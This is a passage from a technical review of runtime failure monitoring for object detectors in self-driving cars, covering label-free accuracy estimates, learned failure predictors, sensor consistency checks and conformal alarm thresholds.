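where $h_i$ is the box's confidence and the weight $\sigma_C$ is close to 1 below a confidence of 0.5 and close to 0 above it. The score therefore reflects mainly the low-confidence boxes. A high value goes with a low mAP, because it means that the detector keeps returning to a place where it is unsure and where there is often no object.

The reliability score covers the confident boxes. With $h_{ij}$ for the confidence of candidate $j$ around final box $i$, it is

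$$S^{R} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,h_i>0.5}\sum_j \sigma_R(h_{ij})}{\sum_{\text{all candidates}} \sigma_R(h_{ij})}$$

The weight $\sigma_R$ rises from about 0.2 for weak candidates to about 1 for strong ones. Suppose a final box with a confidence of 0.95 has candidates at 0.9 and 0.8, and another with 0.35 has candidates at 0.3 and 0.2. The first pair contributes 1.95 of a total weight of 2.48, so the reliability is 0.79. A high value goes with a high mAP. The final estimate uses the averages of both scores over the batch:

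$$\widehat{\text{mAP}} = w_0 + w_1\bar S^{C} + w_2\bar S^{R}$$

PCR does not transfer directly to detectors such as YOLO26, which skip non-maximum suppression.

Yoo and colleagues fitted the line in two ways. One used photo edits like those of Yang and colleagues. The other used ten corruptions, including noise, fog and snow, at five severities, again giving 50 copies of 250 images per dataset. The table shows the error in mAP points, averaged over four detectors:

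| Score | Vehicles, edits | Vehicles, corruptions | Pedestrians, edits | Pedestrians, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| ATC | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| PCR | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The paper gives two values for PCR's overall error on vehicles, 5.03 in the text and 4.61 in the table. The eight results behind it average 4.61, so the table is right. (For pedestrians the text has 3.60 and the results average 3.57.)

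PCR has the lowest error in every column. For comparison, an engineer with no label-free score could guess that a new dataset has the average mAP of the other nine. On the unaltered vehicle datasets, that guess would be off by 5.2 points on average. PCR is clearly more accurate than the guess when fitted on photo edits, but slightly less accurate when fitted on corruptions. The guess would be useless as an alarm because it never changes, but its error shows how easy the test was. All the test datasets were undamaged, and mAP on the vehicle sets ranged only from about 26 to 44.

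The choice of images used for fitting mattered as much as the choice of score. With the same detector and test images, box stability had an error of 3.1 points when fitted on photo edits and 13.5 points when fitted on corruptions.

### Error at higher severity

Yoo and colleagues also fitted a separate line to images at each level of corruption and tested each line on clean images. The errors of PCR and box stability both grew with the severity of the corruption, though PCR's error was lower at every level. This shows that lines fitted to heavily corrupted images give poor estimates of performance on ordinary ones, but it doesn't show how the error grows as a car drives into thicker fog.

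Another of their experiments comes closer to that question. It used the tenth of the images in each vehicle dataset on which the detector did worst. PCR's error rose from 5.7 to 13.1 points, and box stability's rose from 9.0 to 13.9. Fitting the line only on copies with an mAP below 5% reduced the errors to 5.6 and 6.7. But using that line at run time would require already knowing that mAP had collapsed, which is what the estimate is meant to detect.

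Consistent failure is a problem for any score based on stability. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, measure how well a detector's boxes agree across several versions of an image with altered lighting or weather. In an idealised scene with one object, which the detector finds in each version with probability $p$, two versions agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

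Two independent versions agree on whether the object is present with probability 0.82, whether the detector finds it 90% or 10% of the time. In practice, the score counts agreement as zero when neither version contains any boxes. This penalises a detector that always misses the object, but also gives zero to a correct output for an empty road.

Manoharan and colleagues use the score to pick which of two detectors did better on an image. On KITTI, the score's pick matched the labels in 95% of cases when they kept only 36% of the images on which the labels showed a clear difference, and in 75% of cases when they kept 67%.

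### Predicting mAP on video

A different approach is to train a second network to recognise poor performance from the detector's internal features. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) labelled each frame a failure if its own mAP was below a chosen limit. They calculated the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every channel in the last layer of the detector's feature extractor, then trained a small classifier to predict failure from these numbers.

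The alarm score was evaluated by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen failed frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On new images from the dataset used for training, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. On a different driving dataset, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. Average confidence did worse in every setting, and on KITTI its AUROC was well below 0.5.

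The paper's alarm went off more often on an unfamiliar dataset, but it was worse at telling good frames from bad ones. With a detector trained on BDD100K, it flagged 52% of the low-mAP frames in BDD100K and 81% of those in KITTI. The KITTI figure looks better than it is, because the AUROC there was only 0.587. With that AUROC, the alarm could flag 81% of the low-mAP frames only if it also flagged at least 28% of the good ones.

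A negligible change of viewpoint can also sharply alter the mAP of a single frame and cause a false alarm. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, the same researchers therefore predicted mAP over a sliding window of ten frames, as one of five grades from worst to best. They trained the detector on one driving dataset and the monitor on a second, then tested both on a third, so the monitor learned from the detector's performance on unfamiliar roads.

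With the detector Faster R-CNN, the monitor flagged 88 to 92% of the windows with an mAP below 0.4, at a false alarm rate of 5%. These are strong results for unfamiliar data, but some of the paper's figures conflict. For one setting with a second detector, the paper reports that the monitor caught 95.3% of such windows at a 5% false alarm rate, but also that it needed a 10.9% false alarm rate to catch 95%.

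Even a perfect prediction of mAP can fail to reveal a dangerous miss because, as *LFA* (2026) points out, averaging over classes can mask individual missed objects. If a detector finds all ten cars in a frame and one of two pedestrians, with no false positives, its AP is 1 for cars and about 0.5 for pedestrians. The mAP is about 0.75, so the frame would pass a minimum mAP of 0.4. *LFA* instead labels a frame as an error if the detector misses any object.

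### The delay of a batch

At ten frames per second, a car needs 25 seconds to collect 250 images, and at 50 km/h it travels about 350 metres in that time. Yoo and colleagues found PCR stable with more than 150 test images, which would take 15 seconds and 210 metres to collect. Box stability needs 50 images, which would take five seconds and 70 metres.

A sliding window gives a new estimate with every frame but still reacts slowly. Suppose accuracy drops suddenly from 90% to 40%, and the alarm goes off when the average over 250 frames falls to 70%. Frames from after the drop must then fill 40% of the window, which takes ten seconds, or about 140 metres of travel. A ten-frame window would need only four such frames, but its estimate would be much noisier.

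The 250 images in the experiments were random draws from whole datasets, whereas 250 consecutive frames may show one street, so errors tend to repeat from frame to frame. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of neighbouring frames, and suppose it fades steadily with the distance between frames. Then $n$ frames carry about as much information about average accuracy as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

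independent images. With an assumed correlation of 0.9, 250 frames are worth only 13. For a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error rises from 2.5 points to 11, even if the estimator judges every frame correctly. Matching 250 independent images would take 4,750 frames, or about eight minutes of driving.

A fleet operator can avoid most of this delay by taking one frame from each of 250 cars in different parts of a city. The frames are nearly independent and arrive within seconds, so the operator could quickly notice fog affecting the whole fleet. However, the operator could easily miss mud on a single car's lens, because that car would contribute only one frame in 250.

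## Which signals reveal an individual failure?

An accuracy estimate for a batch of frames reveals a drop late and does not identify the bad frames. To reject a single output, a car needs evidence about that output. Engineers can train a second model on the perception system's past errors, measure how unfamiliar an input is, or check whether several sensors and successive frames agree. A model trained on past errors predicts failures well on images like those it learned from, but much less well on new kinds of images. An input's unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure. Agreement checks can reveal previously unrecorded kinds of errors, as long as the sensors or frames do not all produce the same mistake.

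### Test errors as training data

A failure predictor, like the networks that predicted low mAP on video, is a second model that learns from the detector's successes and failures on labelled images. It learns from individual errors, whereas a lookup table keeps only the number of errors in each condition.

Predicting failure from the input image is an older idea than deep learning. In their survey, Rahman and colleagues describe an early system, Alert, which predicted a vision system's accuracy on an image from hand-designed image features. *Introspective Perception* (2016) argued that predicting failure from raw sensor data works better than using a classifier's own uncertainty. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman list the possible inputs to a failure predictor as raw sensor data, the network's intermediate features,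 its outputs, or a mixture. A predictor that uses only the raw image doesn't need access to the detector's internals, but it has to learn from scratch which images are difficult for that detector.

*LFA* compares outputs with internal features. It takes features from all four stages of the detector's backbone, the part of the network that processes the image before the detector predicts any boxes. It averages each feature map over the image and converts the four resulting lists of numbers to the same length. A small attention module then learns how much weight to give each stage, and a final layer predicts whether the detector missed an object. The table gives the AUROC of this method and two simpler monitors.

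| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last stage only | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

The internal features clearly help on KITTI. On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting, they improve on the confidence scores alone by less than 0.02.

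For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the four-stage monitor missed only 3% of the frames with an error. Its AUROC of 0.716 implies that it also flagged at least 26% of the frames without an error, and more than half of them if its ROC curve is concave, as ROC curves usually are. With that many false alarms, a car that reacted to every alarm would rarely drive normally.

### Where the training errors should come from

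A network makes few mistakes on the images it trained on. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used an image classifier that got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong (0.25%), compared with about 6% of test images. A failure predictor trained on those 127 images would have very few failures to learn from, and they would be atypical. When the researchers plotted the network's features for four classes, the misclassified training images were mostly outliers.

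*LFA* therefore collects its errors from images that the detector never trained on. On KITTI, 60% of the labelled images train the detector, 20% (about 1,500 images) supply errors for the monitor, and the remaining 20% test the result. This leaves the detector with fewer images to learn from. Engineers with little data could instead train five detectors, each on a different four fifths of the images, and collect each one's errors on the remaining fifth. However, the monitor would then learn from the errors of five slightly different detectors instead of those of the detector used in the car.

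Successes and failures are rarely equally common, so *LFA* gives failures a weight equal to the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 300 of 1,500 frames contain an error, each of those frames counts four times as much as a successful one. This weighting stops the monitor from achieving a low training loss by predicting success everywhere, but it also distorts the scores. In this example, a frame with a true failure risk of 20% gets a score of about 50%, so engineers have to recalibrate the score before reading it as a probability.

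### Missed objects

Missed objects are the hardest failures to predict because they leave no box or score. The monitor has to infer the miss from other features of the image, such as poor contrast or a cluttered pavement.

A monitor can search for objects the detector missed. Yatbaz and colleagues describe one method that produces a heat map of regions where the detector may have missed something, and another that learns what missed objects have in common. They note that the second method adds complexity because it works much like an object detector. It may also miss the same dimly lit or half-hidden people as the detector it monitors.

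Most recent predictors make only one prediction per image. When a single missed object makes the whole image a failure, as in *LFA*, the label depends heavily on how many objects the image contains. Suppose a detector finds each person with a probability of 64%, independently of the others. It misses at least one person in 36% of images with one person and in 83% of images with four. A monitor could therefore score well partly by recognising crowds. The label also gives missing a distant person behind a fence the same weight as missing a child in front of the car, although only the child affects the next second of driving.

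### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP; Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal features of the detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a foundation model that learned general image features without human labels. The monitor uses this comparison to predict whether YOLOv8 has missed at least one person.

KGFP takes three feature maps from YOLOv8, which uses their grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells to detect small, medium and large objects respectively. It passes information between the maps, adds them together and cuts the sum into patches. DINO condenses the same image into 768 numbers. Attention layers relate the patches first to one another and then to DINO's numbers.

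Two encoders then compress the results to 64 numbers each. One encoder produces $e_{\text{det}}$ from the refined detector features, and the other produces $e_{\text{DINO}}$ from the DINO features. Both lists are directions in the same 64-dimensional space, and the safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x) = \frac{e_{\text{det}}\cdot e_{\text{DINO}}}{\lVert e_{\text{det}}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\text{DINO}}\rVert}$$

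YOLOv8 and DINO stay fixed during training. The encoders learn from labelled images to make the angle small when the detector found everyone and large when it missed someone. The angle therefore indicates failure only because the encoders were trained on those labels, and it does not measure a natural disagreement between the two networks.

The monitor accepts an image if the score is above 0.843, an angle of less than about 33 degrees. Zimmermann and colleagues chose this limit so that the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of the images in which the detector found everyone. They argue that the design fails safely. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that typically deviates from zero by 0.125, so meaningless features should trigger a warning.

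YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all 2,693 COCO test images, and 84.5% of the people in the images that the KGFP monitor accepted.

The monitor can raise recall by rejecting images, but it finds no additional people. Suppose ten images show one person each, all detected, and an eleventh shows a crowd of 20, of whom the detector finds ten. Recall is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Rejecting the crowd image raises recall on the remaining images to 100%, but ten people are still undetected. The benefit depends on what the car does with rejected images and on what share of images the monitor rejects, which the paper's results tables don't report. That share could be large, because the test images contain four people on average and the detector misses more than a third of them.

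A monitor trained on the same failure labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so general knowledge of the scene is not enough. The angle itself contributes little, because replacing it with an ordinary small network, while keeping both DINO's and YOLOv8's features, still gave 83.7%, nearly as good as the full method. The paper does not test a monitor trained on the failure labels with YOLOv8's features alone, so it is unclear how much DINO contributes. This matters for a car because running DINO on every frame adds a lot of computation.

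KGFP learned from YOLOv8's errors on COCO training images that YOLOv8 had itself trained on. YOLOv8 probably still missed many people in these images, because a person counted as missed unless YOLOv8's score was at least 0.5. KGFP's good result on new COCO images shows that training on such errors can work, but errors on images YOLOv8 had not trained on might have worked better.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

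Collecting failures requires labels, so many monitors instead measure how far an input lies from the training data, an approach called out-of-distribution detection. One common method compares the features of a new image with those of its nearest neighbours among the training images. It draws its offline knowledge from the training set rather than from a record of errors.

Guérin and colleagues make the difference between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs precise. For a model $f$ and the correct answer $\Omega(x)$, they define the model's scope as the inputs it gets right:

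$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A monitor should flag everything outside $D_f$. That set depends on the model, whereas an input's familiarity depends only on the training data.

One of their examples brightens the test images of a classifier. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original images and 80.4% on images twice as bright. For 1,000 images of each kind, the four possible outcomes are:

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
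|---|---|---|
| Familiar (original) | 937 | 63 |
| Unfamiliar (brightened) | 804 | 196 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag every image in the bottom row. It would catch 196 of the 259 errors (76%) but miss the 63 on familiar images, and 804 of its 1,000 alarms would be false.

The researchers measured the effect more widely by simulating such a perfect detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two networks for each set. The detector did best on images of objects from classes the network had never learned, so every output was wrong. Even there, it typically missed more than 7% of all errors. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

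Those tests also contained a far higher proportion of unfamiliar images than a car normally encounters. If the classifier received 1,000 familiar images and ten of unknown objects, it would make about 73 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only the ten errors on unknown objects, or about 14% of the total.

The same problem appears in object detection. Zimmermann and colleagues tested three unfamiliarity measures on ordinary COCO images, and these predicted missed people with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55, barely better than chance. KGFP reached 0.93. The comparison favours KGFP because it was the only method trained on labelled failures, but it also shows how useful those labels are.

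An unfamiliar input is still a useful warning that test results may no longer apply. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to vision-based aircraft landing, notes that many detectors built to find unfamiliar inputs can also find errors.

A little offline knowledge about errors also improves monitors. One simple monitor records the range of feature values in the training images and flags anything outside it. Guérin and colleagues left out the training images that the classifier got wrong, which made the ranges tighter. The monitor then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about the same share of its alarms were correct.

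### Agreement across sensors and time

A consistency check compares outputs that should match, such as the objects found by a camera and by lidar. It needs no examples of past failures. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a method that compares an object detector with a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame. If the tracker still follows a cyclist whom the detector no longer reports, one of them is wrong. The method also compares the left and right images of a stereo camera.

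Rules can also cover several frames. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) cites a rule that if the detector reports a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still report the same cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. The rule reuses offline knowledge in its tolerances, which engineers can set by measuring how much correct outputs vary in labelled drives.

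These checks fail when every source makes the same mistake. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 10% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of pedestrians, and comparing them exposes 90% of the camera's misses. If lidar also misses half of the people the camera misses, because they are far away or partly hidden, the comparison exposes only 50%. This overlap matters more for the check than the accuracy of either sensor, and engineers can measure it in a labelled test.

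*Connected Dependability Cage* tested a check of this kind on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The car drove towards a box with a poster of a car mounted on it. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model reported no vehicle. The monitor stopped the car once the poster entered the zone the car needed for braking and steering. It ignores disagreements outside that zone, which avoids many pointless alarms.

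The design calls for a majority of independent models to confirm each object, but the test used only two. When two models disagree, the check cannot show which one is wrong. The car stopped for a poster, which was the safe choice in this case. The check would have given the same result if lidar had detected a real obstacle that the camera missed.

The same researchers tested an unfamiliarity monitor on a scene with a person lying on the ground. The monitor raised an alarm, but no longer did so after retraining on the recorded scene. They do not report how often either monitor missed failures or raised false alarms.

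### Locating a fault with a diagnostic graph

With more than two outputs, the pattern of disagreements can indicate which one is faulty. Antonante and colleagues use a diagnostic graph, which links each possible fault to the tests that could reveal it.

Their simplest example has a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines the two. One test compares the lidar objects with the camera objects, and another compares the camera objects with the fused ones. If a test fails whenever at least one of its two outputs is wrong, the possible results are:

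| Wrong output | Lidar–camera test | Camera–fusion test |
|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass |
| Lidar | fail | pass |
| Fusion | pass | fail |
| Camera | fail | fail |
| Any two, or all three | fail | fail |

If at most one output is wrong, each pattern of test results has a single explanation, and two failed tests mean a camera fault, but they have several possible explanations if two outputs can be wrong at once. The simplest algorithm in the paper picks the smallest set of faults that fits the results, which here is the camera fault alone.

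Real tests also make mistakes. Let $f_i$ be 1 if output $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{d,i}$ be the probability that the test detects such a fault, and $p_{a,i}$ the probability of a false alarm. The probability that the test passes is then

$$P(\text{pass}\mid f) = \prod_i (1-p_{d,i})^{f_i}\,(1-p_{a,i})^{1-f_i}$$

where the product runs over the outputs that the test compares. Suppose each output is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, with $p_d = 0.9$ and $p_a = 0.02$. When both tests fail, the probability that only the camera is wrong is 77%. The probability that nothing is wrong and both tests raised false alarms is about 3%. Engineers estimate these parameters from labelled runs, so the graph reuses the measured reliability of each test and the frequency of each fault.

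### How many faults can be identified at once

Antonante and colleagues applied the method to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Apollo has camera, lidar and radar detectors and a fusion module. Each of the four outputs can have three kinds of error: a missing or invented object, a wrong position, or a wrong class. These 12 possible faults, plus one inside each module, make 16. Eighteen tests compare every pair of outputs for each kind of error.

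The deterministic graph is guaranteed to identify up to five simultaneous faults if a test always fails when either output is wrong. This number drops to three if a test may pass when both outputs are wrong in the same way. If a test may pass whenever there is any fault, there is no guarantee.

An example explains the drop from five to three. Suppose the camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian who appears in the radar and fusion outputs. Camera and lidar agree, radar and fusion agree, and every comparison between the two pairs fails. The results would be the same if the street were empty and the radar and fusion outputs both showed a pedestrian who wasn't there. Either case involves four faults, two wrong outputs and the two modules that produced them, which is one more than the guarantee covers.

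The experiments used ten kinds of traffic scene, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. In 93.3% of cases, the probabilistic version correctly identified whether a given fault was present, compared with 92.4% for a simple rule that always attributes the fault to the sensor ranked as less reliable. The probabilistic version had a precision of 85% but missed a third of the faults (67% recall).

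Raising an alarm after any failed test was 89% accurate at the easier task of detecting whether anything was wrong, compared with 77% for the probabilistic version, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. If a car only has to slow down when something fails, it may not need the graph. The graph is more useful for choosing a specific response, such as ignoring the camera and relying on radar.

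The tests are crude. The test for missing objects only compares how many objects each sensor detects in the area they both cover. If the camera misses a pedestrian but mistakes a bush for one, the counts match and the test passes.

In another scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar missed it, so all the tests passed and the alarm stopped while the deer was still in the road. A car should therefore not cancel its response as soon as the disagreement ends.

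Redundant sensors are also expensive. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri et al., 2025) replaces them with predictions of how each fault would affect simple quality measures. For example, a camera may find few trackable points because it is damaged or because it faces a blank surface. The robot can turn towards a surface with more texture, and if the number of points stays low, damage becomes the more likely explanation. The method relies on measurements made beforehand under each known fault and assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. A car can't turn freely to test its camera, but its normal movement provides some of the same evidence.

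### New datasets and new weather

A learned failure predictor is a neural network, so distribution shift can degrade it along with the detector it monitors. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by applying KGFP to six new kinds of images without changing its threshold. For each monitor, the table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor accepted.

| Monitor | COCO | Bad weather | Sketches | Tattoos | Average of six new kinds |
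|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 9.5 | 29.1 |
| Distance to training images | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 10.1 | 32.8 |
| DINO features with failure labels | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 8.2 | 30.0 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 11.9 | 34.2 |

KGFP raised the figure by 20 points on COCO but by only five points on average on the new kinds of images. The paper's conclusion gives 85% recall for both familiar and new images, which contradicts its table.

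The results also undermine the argument that the design fails safely. Among the tattoo images that KGFP accepted, the detector missed 88% of the people. By that argument, most of these images should have produced a large angle and a warning. But the encoders evidently do not map unfamiliar images to random directions, and the directions can be close together.

KGFP's ranking of images transferred better than its threshold. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 on COCO to 0.80 on the new kinds of images, still well above the best unfamiliarity measure's 0.69. An engineer with some labelled images from the new setting could therefore choose a better threshold without retraining the monitor.

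The result for bad weather is the most relevant to driving. KGFP reduced the share of people missed from 33.9% to 28.6%, a relative reduction of about a sixth, compared with more than half on COCO. The test was mild, because the detector found a slightly larger share of people in the bad-weather images than in ordinary ones. It is still unknown how the monitor would perform in fog that seriously harms detection.

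Results from driving data also suggest caution about using a monitor on a new dataset. *LFA* trained and tested a separate monitor on each dataset, so its scores are not evidence of transfer. With Faster R-CNN, however, the learned weights show that the monitor relied most on the backbone's second stage on KITTI and its third on BDD100K. A monitor trained on one dataset might therefore rely on the wrong stage on the other. In Rahman and colleagues' tests of per-frame mAP prediction, the AUROC fell when the monitor was moved to a different driving dataset.

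Consistency checks should transfer more easily because they do not depend on what an image looks like. The training data of Antonante and colleagues did not include the deer scene, and the monitor raised no false alarms in ten runs at different times of day and in different weather. But all ten runs used the same scene in the same simulator.

Each test's reliability can also change with the weather. Suppose a camera–lidar test detects 90% of camera faults in clear weather, has a 2% false alarm rate, and the camera is wrong 5% of the time. If the test passes, the probability of a camera fault is about 0.5%. In fog, the camera might be wrong 20% of the time, and the test might detect only half of those faults because lidar misses the same objects. The true probability of a fault after a pass is then about 11%, but a monitor using the clear-weather settings would still report 0.5%.

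## How is the alarm threshold set, and when does its guarantee fail?

Most monitors produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it may go before the car reacts. KGFP, for example, uses a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of good images. Conformal prediction methods use labelled examples to set a threshold with a proven limit on the error rate, and a few dozen examples can be enough. The proof assumes that the examples and the cases met in operation are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Driving in fog with a threshold calibrated in sunshine breaks this assumption.

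### A threshold from ranks

Take $n$ labelled failures, each with an alarm score, where a higher score means more reason to worry. Sort the scores and let the alarm go off at or above the $k$-th lowest. If a new failure is exchangeable with the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The alarm misses it in the lowest $k$ of those places, so

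$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

To keep the probability of a miss at or below a limit $\alpha$, engineers set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score among the $n$ failures, where $k$ is the largest whole number that does not exceed $\alpha(n+1)$. With 50 failures and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and the probability of a miss is 5/51, or 9.8%. With 19 failures and a limit of 5%, it is the lowest score. With 18 failures, even the lowest score gives a probability of 5.3%, so only an alarm that is always on meets the 5% limit.

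The same argument can limit false alarms. Engineers sort the scores of $n$ good outputs and warn only when a new score is above the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the usual quantile rule in conformal prediction. The "+1" accounts for the new case and matters in small samples. With 20 good runs and a limit of 10%, the rule picks the 19th score and gives a false alarm rate of 9.5%. The plain 90% quantile is the 18th score, which gives 14.3%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures in robots, uses the uncorrected quantile and therefore calls its error level approximate.

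Limiting false alarms does not limit missed failures, or vice versa. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot's failure alarm on successful runs, so it limits only false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses labelled failures and successes to test every candidate threshold against limits on both errors. If no threshold passes, the method abstains.

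Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied the limit on misses to a driver-warning system. Existing software predicted where other road users would go, and the score was the predicted distance to them. The researchers used one trajectory per recorded scene because trajectories from the same scene are correlated. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes, the share of unsafe situations without a warning stayed within the proven bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

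The guarantee holds for any score, but the alarm is usable only if the score is informative. In the researchers' second test, on a robot that picks up objects, they set a 5% limit on missed failures. The alarm missed 5% of failed grasps and had a false alarm rate of 11%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, misses stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90 and 95%.

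### A limit on the share of objects missed

An object detector can miss two of five pedestrians, which is neither a complete success nor a complete failure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the quantile rule to losses of this kind. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be the share of labelled objects in image $i$ that the detector misses when it keeps only boxes scoring at least $\tau$, and let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the average over $n$ calibration images. Engineers choose the highest $\tau$ for which

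$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The term $1/(n+1)$ allows for the new image, whose loss could be as high as 1. If the inequality holds, the average loss over all $n+1$ images is at most $\alpha$, whatever the new image contains. Because the images are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss is that average.

The proof needs one more step, because engineers choose $\tau$ without seeing the new image. If they could see all $n+1$ images, they would choose a threshold at least as high as $\tau$. Since lowering the threshold never increases the number of missed objects, $\tau$ is at least as safe as that threshold.

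Solving for the observed miss rate gives

$$\hat R(\tau)\le\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

For a 20% limit, the observed rate may be at most 19.2% with 100 calibration images and 16% with 20. With four images it must be zero, and with three no threshold qualifies. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the quantile rule. For 50 failures and a 10% limit, it allows four misses, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

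The method works only if a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The share of reported boxes that are wrong can increase. If an image has a wrong box with a score of 0.9 and a correct one with 0.8, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 removes the correct box, and the share of wrong boxes rises from half to all. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that for such losses the true average can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever limit the engineers set. The remedy is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also discusses a less conservative correction, applied to the average loss instead of each image's loss, but that correction's guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

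### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the average miss rate. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this average is taken over both the new case and the random choice of calibration data, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a bad threshold. With 19 independent calibration failures and a 5% limit, the chosen threshold has a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) of missing more than 5% of future failures. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 calibration failures. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which picks a threshold that keeps the error rate below the limit with high probability, not just on average.

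Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a medical model to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many splits. Part of that variation comes from the finite size of the test sets.

The average can also hide poor performance in one condition. A detector that misses 12% of objects in clear weather and 50% in fog still meets a 20% limit on the average miss rate if one image in five is foggy.

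The loss defined above is averaged over images, not people, so a low average can hide many missed people. If a detector finds the only pedestrian in each of nine images and misses all 20 in a tenth, the average loss is 10%, but it has missed 20 of 29 people. A limit on the average loss also doesn't guarantee that the detector will find a person in any particular frame.

Frames from one drive are not exchangeable with frames from another, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore reduces each calibration trajectory to a single score and compares whole trajectories. This respects the exchangeability assumption but leaves far fewer calibration examples. A thousand frames from 20 drives provide only 20 examples, so the limit cannot be set below 1/21, or 4.8%.

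*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) also calibrated on whole runs, using 50 simulated unsafe flights at a time. It counted a run as missed unless an alert came at least a quarter of a second before the failure. The measured miss rate stayed below the theoretical bound.

Even with whole trajectories, future misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who may face one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but a great deal to a company with a large fleet. If fog over a city makes the alarm fail in one car, it may fail in hundreds at once.

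### One detector in fog and at night

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the downsides of limiting missed detections in bad weather. They used YOLOv8x, a large detector trained on COCO, without retraining it. For each condition, they used conformal risk control to set the confidence threshold, with a 20% limit on the average share of objects missed per image. The test images came from BDD100K and from DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand.

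| Test condition | Threshold calibrated on | Share missed | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | all DAWN weather together | 25.1% | not reported |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | the same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | clear days | 28–36% | not reported |
| BDD100K, night | the same night condition | within the 20% limit | 43–117 |

In fog, the single global threshold missed more than 20% of objects in 98% of 200 random splits, so the failure was not due to an unlucky split. The calibration data included fog, but easier weather offset it in the average.

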